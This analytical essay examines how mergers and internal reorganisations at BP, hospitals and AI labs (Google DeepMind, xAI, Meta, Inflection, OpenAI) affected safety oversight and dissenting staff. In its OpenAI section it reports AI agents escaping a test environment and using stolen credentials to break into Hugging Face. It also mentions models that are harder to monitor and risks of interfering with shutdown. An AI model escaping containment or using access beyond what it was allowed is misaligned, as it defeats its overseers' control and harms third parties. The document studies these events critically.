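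At the board's urging, BP had also set up an independent panel, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine all five of its American refineries. The panel's 2007 report distinguished personal safety (preventing injuries such as falls and cuts) from process safety (preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks). BP had taken its declining injury rate as a sign that its refineries were safe, although a plant can prevent more falls while its pressure vessels deteriorate. A merged AI lab could make the same mistake if it took a drop in rude or false answers from its chatbot as evidence that its models weren't hiding anything.

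The panel found a lack of trust and openness between managers and workers at Texas City, Whiting and Toledo. The first two had belonged to Amoco, but Toledo was already BP's before the merger, so the merger can't fully explain the problem.

The Chemical Safety Board asked regulators to make oil and chemical companies assess the safety effects of mergers, reorganisations, job cuts and budget cuts. Companies would then review a merger for hazards in advance, as they would a new piece of equipment. The equivalent for an AI lab would be to record, before the deal, who performs each safety check and who will perform it afterwards.

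### How the harm builds up

Four steps recur in these cases.

| What happens | Clearest evidence | How it might look in a merged AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| The merger absorbs managers' attention | London services that went for months without enough managers | The safety team has no head for half a year while executives settle the new structure |
| The company cuts costs after the deal | BP's 25% cut across its refineries | Every team gives up a quarter of its budget, including the one that tests models for hidden behaviour |
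| Local knowledge gets lost | The labour ward where staff didn't call the backup doctor | Nobody left knows which test results the small lab used to recheck by hand |
| Nobody owns a warning | The Birmingham deaths, still waiting for an outside review after six years | A researcher's report goes to a committee that no longer meets |

No single case contains good evidence of all four steps, and each step can happen without a merger. A pandemic can distract managers, and a fall in the oil price can prompt cuts. A merger is unusual because it makes several of the steps likely at once, and they make one another worse. For example, a distracted manager may not notice that a budget cut has removed the only person who understood a warning.

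Clear ownership isn't enough, either. At Cidra and Ranbaxy, people with the power to act heard the warnings and did nothing, and the problems became public only because Eckard and Thakur went outside their companies.

### The mergers that nobody investigates

Most inquiries follow disasters, so they are a poor guide to how often mergers lead to disaster. Half of England's general hospitals merged between 1997 and 2006. Even if merging had no effect on safety, about half of the hospitals that later had a scandal would have merged first. Investigators at each merged hospital would have found staff who resented the merger, and could easily have listed it among the causes. An inquiry into any one hospital would read much the same whether mergers had doubled the risk of a scandal or left it unchanged.

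Whistleblower cases have a similar bias. If GSK had listened to Eckard and cleaned up the factory, there would have been no seizure, guilty plea or court record. Some merged companies must have acted on such warnings, but outsiders can't count them. Critics who gave up quietly also leave no record, which biases the evidence in the other direction.

The London study largely avoids this problem. It began with every trust merger in the city over two years and chose four case studies to cover different kinds of trust and different parts of London. It found long delays, anxious staff and missed savings, but also better training in two of the four trusts and a stronger voice for some small services. A typical merger is probably closer to these mixed results than to Texas City.

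## AI labs that were taken over or combined: Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Inflection

Few frontier labs have changed hands, so we can examine the main cases whether or not trouble followed, as the London researchers did with hospital trusts. But no official inquiry has examined these labs' internal messages or questioned their staff. In each case, the most useful comparison is with what the lab was doing before the deal.

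### How DeepMind lost its independence

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London lab, in 2014. It reportedly promised the founders that an ethics board would oversee their technology and that nobody would use it for military purposes. Google never named the board's members, but it let DeepMind keep its own leaders, offices and research programme.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had negotiated with Google for years for a separate legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control the most powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. DeepMind merged with Google Brain two years later, so the merger can't have caused DeepMind to lose the argument over final control.

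The merger made Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind founder, chief executive of the combined lab. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became Google's chief scientist. In terms of leadership, the deal was closer to a reverse takeover than to absorption by Google Brain. But it served Google's purpose, which was to catch up after ChatGPT's release five months earlier. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", and also promised responsible development.

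Google then moved more groups under Hassabis. It moved its responsible-AI researchers in April 2024 to bring them closer to the people building the models, then the Gemini chatbot app team that October and a developer tools team in early 2025. These moves could help safety researchers find problems earlier, but Hassabis, who ultimately oversaw their work, now also had to make a consumer product succeed.

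### What Google DeepMind publishes

Publishing a paper lets researchers raise a concern with people outside their reporting line. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made this harder by holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and requiring researchers to convince more colleagues before they could publish. Staff also described resistance to papers that showed Gemini in a bad light. The company replied that its new rules preserved researchers' ability to publish.

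Google had begun to restrict publication before the merger. According to the Washington Post, Dean told his researchers in February 2023 that they could share their work only after the company had turned it into products. A month later OpenAI, which hadn't merged with anyone, withheld basic facts about GPT-4. The merger may still have extended this publication rule to DeepMind, much as dialysis chains imposed their manuals on the clinics they bought.

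Romano and Balan advise checking a buyer's record before a deal, which would have been useful here. In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove her name from it. She says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation. Either way, an outsider could have known by 2021 how Google might treat an inconvenient paper.

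The growth of DeepMind's safety research is evidence on the other side. In August 2024, leaders of its AGI safety and alignment team wrote that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by a further 37% so far in 2024. The team nearly doubled (1.39 × 1.37 = 1.90) over a period that included the merger. These figures come from the team itself and don't show whether it grew faster than the rest of the lab, but they rule out the possibility that the merged lab simply got rid of its safety researchers.

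Google DeepMind also published more about its safety plans after the merger. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first released in May 2024, sets levels of dangerous capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A revision in September 2025 added the risks of a model manipulating people on a large scale or interfering with attempts to shut it down. Neither Google Brain nor DeepMind had published such a framework before the merger, but other labs were adopting similar ones at the time, and governments were asking for them.

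Google's reports on individual models have been less consistent. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published a safety report on it only about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a commitment it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and had tested the model thoroughly. In November, it released Gemini 3 Pro together with a report on the model's dangerous capabilities. This looks more like a response to criticism than a steady decline in safety culture.

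### DeepMind staff and military work

The clearest sign that DeepMind's staff lost influence concerns military contracts, a separate issue from whether a model is safe to release. DeepMind had once been promised that nobody would use its work for military purposes, and for several years Google's own policy was close to that promise. In 2018, after about 4,000 employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI.

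Time magazine reported that nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in May 2024 asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations. Google kept its cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, which it said was not aimed at weapons or intelligence work. The signatories made up about 5% of DeepMind but only about 0.1% of the 180,000 people at Google's parent company, whereas the 4,000 employees who protested in 2018 made up about 5% of the whole company.

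This comparison suggests how consolidation can dilute dissent. If DeepMind had been independent, the letter would have gone to executives who depended on those researchers and could cancel the contract themselves. Instead, the researchers were objecting to business another division had won. But Google had also become much less tolerant of protest since 2018 and much keener on government customers, so the smaller share of staff can't explain the whole difference. Any dilution also dates mainly from the 2014 purchase.

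The objections continued in 2026. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that the research engineer Sofia Liguori left over current military contracts rather than fears of a future AI catastrophe. Other employees tried to unionise. On 12 November, the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report.

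The two sides disagree about whether Google had listened before that. Union official John Chadfield said management had refused to negotiate and had left the matter to its personnel department. Google spokesperson Tom Hewett said the company had listened to staff who wanted a union and to those who didn't, and had "acted in good faith from the outset". *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) explains that Google also agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices, but only after a new law gave unions a right of access.

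The organisers want more than better pay. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), the union would negotiate for about 1,200 people in London, and its supporters want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially work on technology that would let armies automate killing. Such a right would protect individual objectors, but managers could give the work to someone else. It would constrain Google only if so many skilled people refused that the work stopped.

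The union drive shows that the merger didn't silence DeepMind's staff, but it also suggests that many of them had stopped expecting ordinary objections to work. A similar campaign might have been harder to organise at a start-up with 50 employees, so collective dissent may be easier in a large merged lab, even if each person's objection has less influence.

### xAI joins X, then SpaceX

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and presented it as a safer alternative to OpenAI. xAI took over his social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both deals as "between entities under common control", because Musk already controlled all three companies. The deals could therefore combine staff, products and money, but could not bring in a new owner with a different attitude to safety.

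The merger with X is the more informative of the two, because it joined an AI model, Grok, to a network with hundreds of millions of users. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of the two companies for their Washington Post investigation, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. They found that the xAI team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had only two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at rivals.

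X's own safety staff repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let people make illegal sexual images of celebrities or children. But two former employees said the staff found it hard to work out which xAI team to contact. X's existing defences also didn't suit the new product, because X usually caught images of child abuse by comparing them with a database of known ones, and a newly edited photograph wouldn't be in it.

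In early December 2025, three of the senior people responsible for product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour at xAI announced they were leaving. The same month, xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could use them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors and blamed any failures on people manipulating the system. The companies restricted the tools, and xAI began recruiting more safety staff.

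This resembles what Haas found when doctors worked in unfamiliar hospitals. The people who understood how users abuse a social network didn't know whom to call at the lab that could change the model. But this doesn't show that the merger caused the scandal. Grok had been available on X since 2023, when the two were separate companies, and former employees say that Musk pushed for fewer restrictions to attract users. xAI had also been lax about safety reporting in ways that had little to do with X. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without the safety report that rivals usually publish, and added one the following month.

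The SpaceX deal took effect on 2 February 2026. Within nine days, two more of xAI's 12 founders had announced their departure, including Jimmy Ba, who had led both research and safety. This brought the total to six, but *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) lists four who had left before the deal, the first in mid-2024. Nolan describes the reasons as unclear and mentions tension over the pace of work and Musk's frustration with some of the products.

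Musk said that some people had to go in a reorganisation meant to "improve speed of execution". Former employees told The Verge that colleagues had become disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and lack of safeguards, and one said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Some people may have been pushed out while others left over safety. Several employees also used money from the takeover to leave and start their own companies. A merger can cause departures that have nothing to do with protest, so a count of resignations would exaggerate the harm to dissent.

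### What the Kim lawsuit can and can't show

In June 2026, Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024, sued xAI and SpaceX for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Kim alleges that Ba, his supervisor, fired him shortly before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba ignored those instructions. The companies did not immediately comment, and no court has yet tested the claims.

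Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) confirms that Kim lost his job in September 2025. SpaceX bought the lab about five months later, so his case can't show the effect of that purchase. He was fired about six months after the merger with X, but his complaint, as reported, is about a supervisor's decisions, not the merger.

The lawsuit is still useful evidence about safety culture at xAI when it was a separate lab. If Kim is right, an engineer couldn't safely press for more testing there, even though xAI's written framework from the same year had scored 75% for "speak-up culture". The lawsuit also changes how to interpret Ba's departure, because a count of safety leaders who left after the SpaceX deal would include Ba, who Kim says was the person blocking safety work.

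### xAI as part of a public company

Musk said in May 2026 that xAI would stop being a separate company, according to the Chinese news report *马斯克AI公司更名，正式变为SpaceXAI* (凤凰网科技, 2026). It became SpaceXAI in July, five months after the merger (Moon, 2026, *xAI Is Now Officially Known As SpaceXAI*). In October Musk announced another name, SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). The new names aren't evidence about safety, and losing separate status didn't change who had the final say, because Musk already controlled both companies.

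SpaceX also bought the coding start-up Cursor for $60 billion, completing the deal in August (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX Has Officially Acquired AI Coding Startup Cursor*). In November it laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its tool for making images and videos (The Information, *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*). Those cuts are hard to interpret because a smaller team may release fewer risky features but may also have fewer people to fix existing ones.

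SpaceX then nearly made a larger merger with Tesla, Musk's car company. In October, Musk argued that combining the two would help them work together on chips, robots and software (Rao and Hoffman, *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion*, 2026). The companies ended their talks in December because they couldn't agree on a valuation (ABC News, *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation*, 2026).

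The SpaceX deal may have made xAI more accountable in one respect. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, so it had to publish a description of its risks, which a private lab would not have had to do. Its filing disclosed regulators' inquiries into Grok, including an Irish investigation, according to The Jerusalem Post.

A shareholder group complained in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX's IPO filing had left out the exodus of xAI's founders (Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026)). Shareholders can do little beyond complaining, because Musk can decide any matter that needs their approval and can choose a majority of the board, according to the filing. The company also plans to use exemptions from some of the stock exchange's governance rules.

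### Meta puts its researchers under a new lab

Meta combined its AI groups mainly by reorganising and hiring. Its oldest group, Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), dates from 2013 and published most of its work openly. Meta also had a central safety group, the Responsible AI team, which it broke up in late 2023, well before its best-known reorganisation. It moved most of the team to its generative AI group and said this would spread their expertise.

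That reorganisation began in June 2025, two months after Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many users. Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and put him in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta also recruited researchers from rivals, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million in pay. By August, FAIR was one of four groups in the division, and its work was meant to contribute to the large models that a new group of recruits was training.

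In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division, including some at FAIR, but spared the new group. Wang told staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". That is a reasonable aim for a company with too many layers of management, but it could also unintentionally leave staff with fewer chances to raise safety objections. The same week, according to the New York Times, Meta laid off staff who reviewed its products for privacy risks and moved more of that work to automated systems. Meta said it would maintain high standards of compliance.

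FAIR's founder, Yann LeCun, who had begun reporting to Wang, announced in November that he was leaving to start a company. The Information had reported that he was unhappy about a new rule requiring extra review before FAIR could publish. His main disagreement was scientific, since he doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. He is not a cautious dissenter in the sense used here, because he has long dismissed fears that AI threatens human survival. His departure is a better example of Comanor and Scherer's concern that mergers would end parallel lines of research. LeCun's research continued outside the company because he could raise money for it.

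Meta had been the leading American advocate of releasing AI models for anyone to download. In July 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly. This change could count as more cautious, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but not one that people have downloaded. Keeping models private also protects an expensive investment from competitors, so the change is weak evidence of a stronger safety culture.

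### What happened to Inflection's promises

Inflection made a chatbot called Pi and trained its own large models. In July 2023 it was one of seven companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities before release and publicly reporting their limits. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its technology. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded both Inflection and DeepMind, became head of Microsoft's consumer AI business and reported to Microsoft's chief executive.

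The promises stayed with Inflection after most of its staff left. Two months later, the company signed new ones at the Seoul summit, where companies pledged to publish plans for handling severe risks. That November, its new chief executive, Sean White, told TechCrunch that Inflection would no longer compete to build the most advanced models. The company therefore had little work left that its commitments applied to, and didn't have to break them.

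The people who moved to Microsoft still worked under commitments, since Microsoft had made the same promises as Inflection and published its own framework in February 2025. The industry therefore didn't lose a unique rule, but it did lose an independent company that could have set a stricter example. How much that mattered depends on whether Inflection would have stayed at the frontier. Britain's competition authority treated the deal as a merger and cleared it in September 2024 because it didn't consider Inflection a strong enough competitor for the loss to matter much.

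Suleyman's new position is the best argument that this deal made caution more influential. He went from running a small lab at Inflection to a job where he could speak for one of the world's largest companies. In November 2025 he announced a Microsoft team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays under human control. He later said that Microsoft would stop developing a system that threatened to escape that control. These are statements of intention by an executive who also has products to sell, and they will be stronger evidence if Microsoft ever delays a model because of them.

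### The cases compared

| Deal | Who ended up in charge | What happened to safety staff | What had begun before the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind and Google Brain, 2023 | DeepMind's founder, under Google's chief executive | The alignment team nearly doubled by August 2024 | Google's control, limits on publishing, the rush to answer ChatGPT |
| xAI and X, 2025 | Musk, as before | xAI's team had two or three people for most of 2025, and three senior staff announced their exits in December | Grok's place on X and Musk's dislike of restrictions |
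| SpaceX and xAI, 2026 | Musk, as before | The head of research and safety left, while xAI was recruiting new safety staff | Four founders' departures, Kim's dismissal, the image scandal |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025 | A newly hired outsider | Meta cut privacy reviewers the same week as AI researchers | The break-up of the Responsible AI team in 2023 |
| Microsoft and Inflection, 2024 | Inflection's co-founder, within Microsoft | Most of the whole staff moved | Inflection's difficulty in paying for ever larger models |

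The last column lists many of the changes that critics blame on consolidation. Google restricted publishing before the merger, and the worst evidence about safety at xAI predates its purchase by SpaceX. The timing fits best for the confusion between X's safety staff and xAI, which could arise only once the companies' products and teams overlapped, and for FAIR's loss of standing within Meta.

### Would the labs have changed anyway?

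Commercial pressure is the most serious rival explanation, because it probably caused several of the deals as well as the changes that followed them. Google merged its labs after ChatGPT appeared, Meta reorganised after Llama 4 disappointed, and xAI needed money for chips and electricity. Suppose five of ten labs have fallen behind. Four of those five merge, and so does one of the five leaders. Every lab that has fallen behind cuts its testing, whether or not it merges, and none of the leaders does. Four of the five merged labs will then have cut their testing, compared with one of the five that stayed separate, even though merging made no difference.

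New products also affected these labs, separately from the mergers. A lab that only publishes research has no launch dates to meet, so DeepMind would probably have felt more pressure once it began making a chatbot for Google, even if Google Brain had stayed separate. The December 2025 scandal at xAI likewise followed the launch of a particular feature. Managers could have delayed that feature without undoing the merger, or launched it without a merger through a contract between two separate companies.

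Leadership explains the most at xAI, where the same person set priorities before and after both deals. At Meta, the reorganisation and the new leader arrived together, as the merger and the new chief executive did at the Birmingham hospitals, so outsiders can't separate their effects. Hassabis led DeepMind before the merger and Google DeepMind after it, yet the lab's publishing rules and its position on military work changed, which suggests that the cause was Google's influence or competition rather than a change of leader.

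Labs that stayed independent offer a rough and very small control group. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, a year before Google dropped its weapons pledge, so a lab didn't need to merge to make that change. Anthropic, which also has no parent company, refused in early 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In response, the government ordered agencies to stop using its products. Researchers at DeepMind had asked for similar limits, but neither they nor their lab still had the authority to set them.

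## OpenAI: safety teams folded into research, and staff who objected

OpenAI has repeatedly combined, split and closed its own safety teams, and its staff have objected in public letters, resignation essays and court testimony. No other lab's internal mergers and open dissent are as fully documented. OpenAI has never merged with another frontier lab, although its board once tried to arrange a merger.

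### An exit that created a competitor

The OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic left around the end of 2020. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela had led its safety and policy work. Dario has since said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

The staff who left to found Anthropic were some of OpenAI's most senior advocates of caution, but they continued to influence OpenAI after leaving. Anthropic published a policy for handling dangerous capabilities in September 2023, three months before OpenAI published its own. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Anthropic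 also gave later dissenters somewhere to go, but it added another well-funded competitor to the AI race.

### How the staff overruled the board

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Because the directors answered to a non-profit with a mission to benefit humanity, and not to investors, their formal veto was as strong as anyone's at a frontier lab. Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, led the effort, and the board said it fired Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" (Fortune, 2024).

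That weekend, the board approached Anthropic, a lab with a more cautious reputation, about a merger in which Amodei would run the combined company. Sutskever later testified that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were more supportive, and that it went no further because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

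The threat worked because OpenAI couldn't operate without these people and another employer was ready to take them all. But they used their leverage to defeat the one body that could overrule the chief executive. The board had explained little, and its interim chief executive said it hadn't acted over a specific disagreement about safety, so the letter doesn't show that employees opposed caution. Jan Leike, who ran a safety team with Sutskever, also called on the directors to resign. Employees had money at stake too, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Some later told Business Insider they had felt pressure to sign.

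Staff leverage therefore helps the majority get what it wants, which may differ from what a cautious minority wants. OpenAI kept releasing models after many of its safety researchers left in 2024.

The episode also shows how a merger meant to make a lab more careful could fail, because a board can hand over the lab's models and contracts but can't make its researchers come. If 700 people had moved to Microsoft, Anthropic would have merged with a company of about 70. Those who left could have rebuilt their lab inside Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and plenty of computing power, and the number of frontier labs would have stayed the same.

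### The teams that closed in 2024

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. It publicly pledged 20% of its computing power to the team, according to Lawfare. Sutskever and Leike, who led the team, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it almost immediately. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said the team had struggled to get computing power. The newsletter Obsolete cites reporting that the team never received the amount OpenAI had promised.

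Lawfare concluded that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. That goes further than the evidence, because a company might break up a team that had just lost both its leaders even if it still took the risk seriously. But the case is evidence that a separate safety team is not enough to keep a company cautious. Superalignment had its own leaders and a public promise of resources, but other people still decided how much computing power it got.

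In October 2024, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned after more than six years. He cited limits on what he could publish as one reason, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team and moved its work into other departments. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who had worked closely with him, then left too and told colleagues that his exit had prompted her decision (Futurism). Threshold models predict this kind of chain of departures, though hers is the only one here documented as prompted by another.

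OpenAI disbanded a third team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) proposes judging how seriously AI companies take safety by how long their safety teams survive. It counts Mission Alignment as the second safety team OpenAI closed in under two years, but it would be the third if AGI Readiness were included. The measure depends on what counts as a safety team, and it doesn't show whether a closed team's work stopped or moved elsewhere.

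### Safety moves under research

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a research leader and gave the new post to Mia Glaese. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. Stan describes this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. It isn't clear that the reorganisation made Heidecke leave, because Stan's article puts it before his departure in one place and after it in another.

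Boeing did the opposite after its second 737 MAX crash, changing its structure so that engineers no longer reported to managers responsible for cost and schedule. The comparison is imperfect because Glaese runs research, not sales. But research leaders have deadlines too, and at a frontier lab the most important is usually the deadline for the next model.

In August, OpenAI disputed a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's work among existing teams. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's reply, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", but the Financial Times didn't withdraw its report. OpenAI also said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for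 AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to Jain.

The two sides mostly agree about who does the work, but disagree about whether specialists in separate teams who share a boss still make up a team. Nobody seems to have lost a job. The arrangement wasn't entirely new. When the previous head of Preparedness stepped down in April 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the work. OpenAI advertised for a new head that December, so it evidently wanted someone in overall charge again.

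Dividing the work by subject can leave an unacceptable overall risk unnoticed, even if every specialist stays. Suppose OpenAI would accept a 5% chance of disaster from any one type of risk and a 10% chance overall. The specialists put the biological risk at 3%, the cyber risk at 4% and the risk from self-improvement at 4%. Each can truthfully report that the model is within the 5% limit. But if the risks are independent, the overall chance is 10.6%, which is above the 10% limit. Someone has to combine the three figures and have the authority to act on the result. By OpenAI's account, that person would be Jain, who reports to the head of research.

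### Three dismissals

Also in July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Around the end of September, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's own investigation of the break-in. The third, Jasmine Wang, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

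OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work required, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The company told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. Chan reports that OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published the details. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure.

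The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on X.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak, technical contact for METR's investigation | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its policies for an unprecedented investigation |
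| Balesni, who worked with other labs on keeping AI models possible to monitor | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers and never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang, who helped lead work on safety cases | Access to an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting and had asked for its removal, then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

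All three deny leaking a story to The Information about a new model design that would be harder to monitor. They point out that the article damaged their own efforts to agree with other companies on limits for such designs. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

The two accounts differ more over the rules than over what happened. Wang acknowledges that she opened the email, and Korbak and Balesni acknowledge that they talked extensively to outsiders. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say they followed the norms of the time. Both could be partly right, because a company can enforce a genuine rule mainly against people it finds inconvenient. OpenAI could largely settle the question by showing its written policy from that summer and how it treated employees who shared similar information for commercial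 reasons. The researchers have an obvious interest in presenting their conduct as normal.

Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him. His account is at least consistent with worries about the July merger, though not with a simple story in which product managers silence the safety staff. The head of safety now reported to a research executive, and an unnamed research leader wrote the memo defending the firings to staff. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", the leader wrote, adding that they "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

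But OpenAI had a similar dispute before that merger. In April 2024, it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that the company was really unhappy about a security memo he had sent to the board. Superalignment still existed then, led by Sutskever and Leike, so having a separate safety team evidently didn't prevent such a dismissal.

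Korbak and colleagues say the firings have made staff still at OpenAI afraid to speak, which would be a larger loss than the three jobs. In July 2026, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for pacing, along with hundreds of people at other labs. They were probably less than a tenth of OpenAI's staff, compared with the more than 90% who had signed in support of Altman in 2023, but the petition was still a large public act of dissent. If a similar petition now drew far fewer signatures, that would be evidence that staff are afraid to speak, although some people might have changed their minds or felt that OpenAI had already met their demands. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR, but this had not happened by mid-November, when the company announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors.

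### Robinson's argument for redundancy

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, two days after the news of the firings. He had spent three and a half years at the company and led the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026)). The press coverage doesn't link his exit to the firings.

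OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He described his former colleagues as smart and well-intentioned, but said a company that sprints from one launch to the next can't take enough care.

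Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which rely on "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). The layers are meant to stop a single human mistake from causing a disaster. For example, if a lab has three safety checks that fail independently, and each misses a dangerous flaw one time in ten, all three will miss it one time in a thousand.

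If there is a 5% chance that a manager under pressure waives all three checks, the flaw gets through about 5.1% of the time, roughly 50 times as often as it would if no one could waive them. Adding a fourth check under the same manager would barely help. Robinson's argument, as reported, isn't about reporting lines, but it clearly implies that redundancy requires at least one check that the person with the deadline can't waive.

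Trial and error is a reasonable approach to AI because developers keep discovering new ways their systems can fail, and they can't design a backup for a failure nobody has imagined. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, know most of the ways a reactor can fail. Releasing a model gradually can reveal unexpected failures while they are still small, but this argument weakens as the first failure gets bigger. A more gradual release to customers also would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing.

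OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure that its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Those measures would add safeguards, but Robinson's complaint was that the company doesn't give people time to use the ones it has, a problem that is harder to fix by adding more.

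### Does it help to put safety under research?

One argument for the July merger is that safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can find problems while there is still time to change the training. A separate team may see the model only when it is nearly finished, and then have to ask for a delay. An executive in charge of both groups can also move computing power from research to safety, which Superalignment's leaders could not do. Finally, integration could reduce secrecy between teams. A former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures were so "siloed" that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it.

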